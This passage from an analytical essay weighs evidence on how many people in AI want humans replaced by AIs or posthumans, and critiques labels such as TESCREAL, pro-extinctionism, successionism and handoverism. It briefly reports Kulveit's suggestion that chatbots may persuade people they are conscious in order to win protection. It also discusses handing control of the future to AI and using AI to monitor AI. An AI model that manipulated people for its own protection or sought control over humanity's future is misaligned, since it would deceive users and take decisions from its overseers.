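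Attendance lists can't fill the gap because people choose which events to attend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people in AI want humans replaced, and that they are 50 times as likely as their colleagues to go to an evening about worthy successors. The share of guests who want replacement would be

(0.02 × 50) / (0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 51%

so a room where most people hold the view is compatible with a profession where hardly anyone does. Anecdotes have a similar problem. Someone who knows a thousand people in AI would know about 20 who want replacement at a rate of 2%, and 20 such conversations would feel like a lot.

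*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and later revised, offers more systematic evidence on a related question. It analyses nearly all of episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, and a third reconciled the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

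The study found 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, with 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. These figures count conclusions rather than people, and "optimistic" generally means that the speaker thinks the danger is small or manageable, not that they wouldn't mind extinction. Common arguments on the optimistic side were that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm us because people design it and it doesn't evolve.

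Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers. Of the 9,182 resulting pairs, 82% were contradictory. The researchers traced each contradiction to its root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Root of the disagreement | Share of roots | Share expected from how often such premises appear |
|---|---|---|
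| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Values therefore divided the two sides less often than the guests' frequent discussion of them would suggest. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree almost completely about the danger of AI, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. If many guests were relaxed about AI because they would welcome being replaced by it, values should have been the root of more disagreements. The fact that they weren't is some evidence that few guests argue that way, at least on a podcast with a large audience.

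However, the study can miss disagreements over definitions, which is where this dispute lies. The four rows add up to about 96%, leaving only about 4% for such disagreements. Yet across all topics, guests left nearly 40% of their definitional premises unstated. Two guests who both call human extinction unacceptable may mean different things by "humanity". The models are meant to infer unstated premises, but they could easily count these two as agreeing if neither guest raised the distinction. The sample is also limited to guests invited by one host, and they may keep unpopular opinions to themselves.

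A survey with the right question would show how common these views are better than the statements critics cite. In past surveys, AI researchers have mostly been asked how likely extinction is, which doesn't show how many of them would object to it. A useful survey would have them say whether a world where AIs flourish and the last biological humans have died peacefully is better than, worse than or as good as a world with both AIs and humans. A random sample of 1,000 researchers would be enough to measure a rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, if the people chosen replied honestly.

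Torres writes that there are about 8.3 billion people on Earth and that "approximately 8.3 billion" of them don't want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over, but cites no survey. Most people surely don't want this, but the rounding could leave out many who do. One per cent of 8.3 billion is 83 million people, more than enough to staff every AI company in the world.

Even a perfect survey wouldn't show how much influence the view has, because a few executives can have more influence than thousands of researchers. The evidence supports attributing the following positions to the best-known figures.

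| Speaker | Kind of evidence | Best-supported position |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Second-hand reports from Tegmark and Musk | Welcomed digital life in 2015; neutral about extinction if Musk's testimony is accurate |
| Peter Thiel | Recorded speech | Wants transformed humans who keep their bodies; says the human race should survive |
| Elon Musk | A short post of his own and sworn testimony | Wants superintelligence to spread; his testimony favours humans and AI together, while the post leaves it open |
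| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Recorded speech, some of it conditional, and signed text | Opposes building superintelligence now; in the long run, somewhere between neutrality and a preference for transformed successors |
| Sam Altman | Reports of his statements and of his plans for his own brain | Wants humans to merge with machines; no clear view on those who don't |
| Dario Amodei | Signed text, plus an inference by Torres | Interested in enhancement and uploads but wary of their risks; no stated wish for replacement |
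| Lanier's unnamed AI workers | Anonymous second-hand report | Replacement by AIs is better, if Lanier describes them accurately |

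## How critics label these views, and the replies

Critics usually write about movements rather than individuals, so they label groups. People then tend to get blamed for the opinions of others who share their label. For example, one popular label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths.

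### TESCREAL

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Two are transhumanism and longtermism, and Brennan describes the other five in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Extropians want to settle space and to create or become many kinds of posthuman mind, and cosmists want nearly the same thing. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Rationalists belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

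Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to build advanced AI, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

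Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. People who share the same assumptions can also disagree about what should be done.

Torres considers the whole bundle of views dangerous, and asks what its believers would refuse to do if they thought paradise depended on it. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on the alarming thought experiments. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between people alive now and future people. Many believers also refuse to follow their arguments all the way, which they call "getting off the crazy train," though Brennan admits that nobody has a principled way to decide where to stop.

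This is a good reply about how these movements have behaved so far. But Brennan also concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on moral philosophy outside the classroom, and that this creates the danger. Their past behaviour is less reassuring about people who might soon control a superintelligence, because nobody has had that much power before.

Brennan concludes that the dispute is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like." Brennan means this as a criticism, since Torres has called for an end to economic growth and technological innovation, and Brennan thinks that would kill many disabled people and premature babies. But people who oppose replacement care very much whether the utopia has any humans in it, and that disagreement remains even if Brennan is right about everything else.

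In October 2026, Torres described TESCREAL as just a name for the dominant Silicon Valley worldview, one that also points to its origins. By this definition, a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts the worldview, whether or not they belong to any of the seven movements. Brennan notes that many people working on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Torres's definition partly answers this objection, because those people could still have absorbed the assumptions, as most voters have absorbed those of liberal democracy. But the definition also excludes effective altruists who reject the worldview, even though the "EA" in TESCREAL stands for effective altruism.

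### Pro-extinctionism and digital eugenics

Torres's other main label, "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism," is about replacement itself. *Call for Abstracts* (Torres, 2025), a notice for a special issue of an ethics journal, defines it as the view that AGI or some other posthuman "ought to replace our species in the coming decades."

Torres then writes that Page, Sutton and various effective accelerationists have endorsed this view, "or something similar," which is a broad qualifier. The notice quotes Sutton as claiming that succession is inevitable, which is a forecast, and Page as calling digital life desirable, which is a value judgment with no deadline. Neither quotation includes that view's "ought."

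One reply is that predicting extinction, accepting it and wanting it are different. The developer who told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome also said he couldn't see another future for humanity. Calling him a pro-extinctionist would be wrong, because he expects humans to survive and doesn't want them to lose control.

One of Torres's two answers is that people don't always admit what they think, and that somebody in Amodei's position would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on denials. But it can't show that a particular person is hiding this view, because people who don't hold it also don't say that humanity should die out.

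The other answer is to look at where people's plans lead. Torres doubts that humans could survive for long beside posthumans, so on this view anyone working towards a posthuman world is in effect working towards human extinction. Even if that forecast is right, "pro-extinctionist" is the wrong word for people who neither expect nor want that result. A mine owner who sends workers into an unsafe tunnel is reckless, but isn't in favour of their deaths. Recklessness is a serious charge, and critics could make it against AI companies without having to prove what anyone secretly hopes for.

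"Digital eugenics" is a vaguer term. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and governments that followed their ideas forcibly sterilised many people. In the notice, Torres puts the phrase in quotation marks and lists it among "trendy views in Silicon Valley," alongside white and Christian nationalism, and pronatalism (the campaign for more births).

The comparison to eugenics fits best when people rank possible children and want the better kind born instead. Yudkowsky does this in his remarks about unenhanced children, and Shiller does it in arguing for artificial ones. The comparison fits Sutton poorly because his case for succession isn't about which children to have. Shiller also rules out force, which was a large part of what made eugenics so terrible. Someone who believes posthumans would be superior may find it harder to avoid another part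 of eugenics, contempt for people judged inferior.

### Transhumanists and environmentalists

In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), Adam Kirsch groups transhumanists, including AI futurists, with "Anthropocene antihumanists," whom the futurists would probably detest. These antihumanists are so appalled by the damage we do to nature that they welcome our disappearance. The Anthropocene is a name for the present age, in which humans have changed the whole planet.

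In The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*, Kirsch admits that many of these thinkers want nothing to do with one another, but he argues that both groups look forward to a world "from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so." He also thinks both offer people who believe in science an absolute moral cause that requires a sacrifice, in this case the human species, and that these people can't easily find such a cause elsewhere.

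According to Kirsch, the main difference is that antihumanists think the universe can be meaningful without any minds in it, while transhumanists think it can't. This seems more important than the similarity, because each group would be horrified by the future the other hopes for. Antihumanists would welcome a green planet with nobody on it, while transhumanists would welcome machines that turned the galaxy into computers.

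*Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, questions parts of Kirsch's pairing, though the reviewer shares his alarm. The reviewer made a similar comparison in 1994, between the transhumanists' robots and the deep ecologists. One of these environmentalists suggested that Sasquatch might represent "a more mature kind of human." The review also notes that some of Kirsch's antihumanists may hope only for the collapse of our present culture. It is also a stretch to present transhumanists as people who want to make sacrifices, since they promise their followers immortality and new kinds of sexual pleasure.

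The astronomer Milan Ćirković attacks the pairing from the transhumanist side. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), he argues that Kirsch has misunderstood evolution, because new forms of life don't have to eliminate old ones. When more complex cells evolved, bacteria survived and found more places to live. Birds and lizards also did well after mammals spread across the Earth. So even if posthumans are the next step in evolution, humans won't necessarily disappear.

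Ćirković is right that extinction doesn't follow, but his examples make survival look more likely than it is. They are about large groups such as birds, which survive even though most bird species that ever lived are extinct, and *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Bacteria also faced little competition from creatures that lived in quite different ways, whereas posthumans might want the same land and power stations as we do. The Neanderthals are a closer precedent, because they lived much as early modern humans did, and they died out.

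His second reply is that a world without humans "in strict morphological sense" could still have our values. This may be true, but here he is arguing that the loss of humans might not matter much, whereas with bacteria he argued that humans would probably still be around. People who accept only the coexistence view can use the first reply but not the second, and Torres would surely take the second as confirmation that transhumanists don't mind losing the species.

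Ćirković's best argument against the symmetry is that extinction prevents all further choices. If the antihumanists got their way, nobody would be left to reconsider, but a civilisation of posthumans could still change course. However, if the posthumans had replaced us, humans would have no more say in that decision than if the planet were empty.

Finally, he claims that most living transhumanists don't see the extinction of ordinary humanity as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He is probably right, but he doesn't cite a survey, and he defines transhumanism so broadly that it includes anyone who thinks people can rationally improve the human condition, such as a doctor who gives vaccines. Kirsch is worried about a much smaller group, and we can't infer what that group wants from the views of everyone who fits this definition.

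The broad definition also weakens Ćirković's attack on Kirsch's middle way, a humanism that rejects both movements. Ćirković thinks this middle way would collapse, because a society that wanted to keep humanity as it is would have to stop technology and evolution. But someone can support medicine, space travel and even modest enhancement while opposing successors to humanity. Ćirković would call this person a transhumanist, though most people would say humanist.

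### The dispute over "successionism"

Journalists have recently preferred the term "AI successionism." Samuel, writing in Vox, defines successionists as people who would hand AI the world "even if that means we go extinct," so the term includes people who would accept extinction without wanting it.

Torres objected in October 2026 that the term is "dangerously misleading." It covers people who want autonomous machines to displace us, which Torres compares to letting an invasive species loose on an island. It leaves out people who want transformed humans to displace us, many of whom strongly reject AI successionism. Torres worries that anyone who reads only about successionists will think these critics are on humanity's side. Torres expects the two camps to argue in public more often about which kind of replacement is best, without debating whether replacement is good.

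The objection is correct but limited. Someone who wants everyone uploaded within 20 years, with no biological humans left afterwards, isn't an AI successionist, because the uploads would come from us. But people who want to stay biological have just as much reason to worry about this view, and an article that presented successionism as the only threat of this kind would leave it out.

Torres's examples are weaker than the objection, because they include Altman and Amodei, neither of whom has clearly said that biological humans should disappear. Torres moves from "AI successionism," which leaves out some people who want humans replaced, to "pro-extinctionism," which includes people who may only want longer lives. Torres used to emphasize machines more. The 2025 notice has "Humans Replaced by AGI" in its title, though its definition allows for other posthumans and its topics include new species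 made by genetic engineering.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, groups people by their moral theory instead. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. This grouping identifies a belief people can argue about, since anyone who rejects the total view has a definite reply to the utilitarians. But it leaves out Thiel, Sutton and Verdon, whose reasons have little to do with adding up happiness.

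### Why the idea might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, focuses more on why anyone would become a successionist than on who the successionists are. Kulveit treats ideas a little like organisms, which spread if they suit their surroundings. An idea can spread because it is true, but also because it makes people feel better.

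He starts with people who build AI and know the arguments that it could kill everyone, which is uncomfortable because they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will outdo them at everything they care about, afraid of a catastrophe, anxious to be on the winning side, and used to thinking of technological progress as good. Successionism is a story that would remove all this distress, because in it they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be wonderful.

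People can assemble such a story from ideas they already have. Kulveit lists contempt for human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the comparison of AIs to children, and claims that the process is inevitable. He adds that chatbots may now spread some of these ideas too, since a chatbot that convinces people it is conscious can win their protection.

This is plausible, but the same distress could lead people to other beliefs. Kulveit notes that many AI developers tell themselves it is better if the good guys build AGI first, or that the risk isn't very high, and he considers successionism a less common result. His account implies that the pressure should be strongest among people closest to building AGI. A survey that found more successionists inside AI companies than outside them would fit his account, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that people who like the idea of successors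 apply for jobs there.

Kulveit's account also doesn't show whether successionism is true, a question he says he is setting aside. A belief that people want to hold may still be true, so their wish to believe it is only a reason to check it carefully. But if AI experts would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is weaker evidence for it.

One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and added that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. That seems right, since people who warn of doom also get to be heroes, and fear spreads at least as easily as comfort. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of ideas about doom and has made notes for an essay on them.

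He does give some direct arguments in an appendix that don't depend on anyone's psychology. The best is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the much bolder claim that the kind we are likely to get would be good. He also argues that humans could still become far wiser, individually and together, so any decision to hand over should wait until they have. Shiller, Faggella and Sutton could all accept that humans could become far wiser. Sutton's forecast is the only reason any of them offers to reject waiting, and it applies only if waiting is impossible.

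### Effective altruism and handing over control

Some recent criticism is about power rather than extinction. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, charges that effective altruists are too closely tied to the AI industry to restrain it, and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead. Either charge could be true without the other, since a movement could depend on AI companies for jobs and still oppose rule by machines.

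Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over our species' future. Williams considers it mainstream among effective altruists, though not unique to them. Teslo distinguishes it from successionism because humans survive a handover, while a successionist may be content for them to vanish.

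Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when writing the essay Williams links to, so the figure is a newcomer's impression. The AI safety community is also distinct from effective altruists. But handover has open and prominent defenders. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander as writing that, if we had satisfied ourselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity."

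Several people in the industry have denied wanting this, though they were responding to the general accusation, not to Williams's article. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their replies. The alignment researcher Jan Leike disavowed what Dean Ball calls a "silent consensus" for handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control by using AI to monitor AI, with trustworthy systems staying ahead of dangerous ones. Amodei rejected the accusation after Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz finds Axios's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI to write code has already surrendered some decisions.

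Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial, and thinks Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer the opposite. Mowshowitz checked Amodei's other public statements and found them consistent with the denial. The closest to an exception was a slide in a 2023 company presentation, which Mowshowitz doubts Amodei wrote. This is fairly good evidence about what Amodei has said, but it doesn't settle what his colleagues want.

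More seriously, Mowshowitz thinks that even if nobody is lying, the companies have no workable plan for building superintelligence while keeping humans in charge. The only good alternative to handover he knows of is not to build superintelligence, because he considers the others he has seen either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, people can sincerely oppose handover and still bring it about. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" similarly says that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but organisations that bet on AI keep winning.

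### Two people under the same labels

Lena and Victor are invented examples. Lena is a longtermist who works for a charity and accepts the total view. She wants no one to build superintelligence for at least 50 years. After that, she hopes people will be free to upload themselves while biological humans live on alongside them, and she would eventually give a thoroughly tested AI the final say over civilisation. Victor is an accelerationist who runs an AI company and cares about growth rather than happiness. He wants thousands of autonomous AIs competing with one another as soon as possible, and thinks they ought to replace humanity within 30 years.

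| Label | Lena | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| TESCREAL | Yes | Yes, if it means the Silicon Valley worldview, since accelerationism isn't one of the seven movements |
| Kirsch's transhumanists | Yes | Yes |
| Digital eugenics | Only if she thinks uploads are a better kind of person | Only if he thinks AIs are a better kind of being |
| Pro-extinctionism, as Torres defined it in 2025 | No | Yes |
| Pro-extinctionism, as Torres applied it in 2026 | Probably, since Torres includes Amodei | Yes |
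| AI successionism | No | Yes |
| Handoverism, as Williams defines it | Yes, eventually | No, because no single AI would be in charge |
| Hendrycks's utilitarians at AI companies | A utilitarian, but not at a company | At a company, but not a utilitarian |

TESCREAL and Kirsch's pairing don't separate them. Handoverism does, but it applies to the cautious person and not to the one who wants humanity gone by mid-century. Torres could reply that Lena's plan would also end in our extinction, only later. But 50 years would give people time to study digital minds, vote on what to do and perhaps refuse, and most people alive today would live much more of their lives.

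"AI successionism" separates Lena from Victor because they want different heirs. That label would no longer separate them if Victor decided that the replacements should be uploads, although he would be no less dangerous to people who wanted to stay human. Torres's 2025 definition would still apply to him but not to Lena. Torres's label is the best of these for telling the two apart, provided that critics use it only for people who think our species ought to be replaced in the coming decades.
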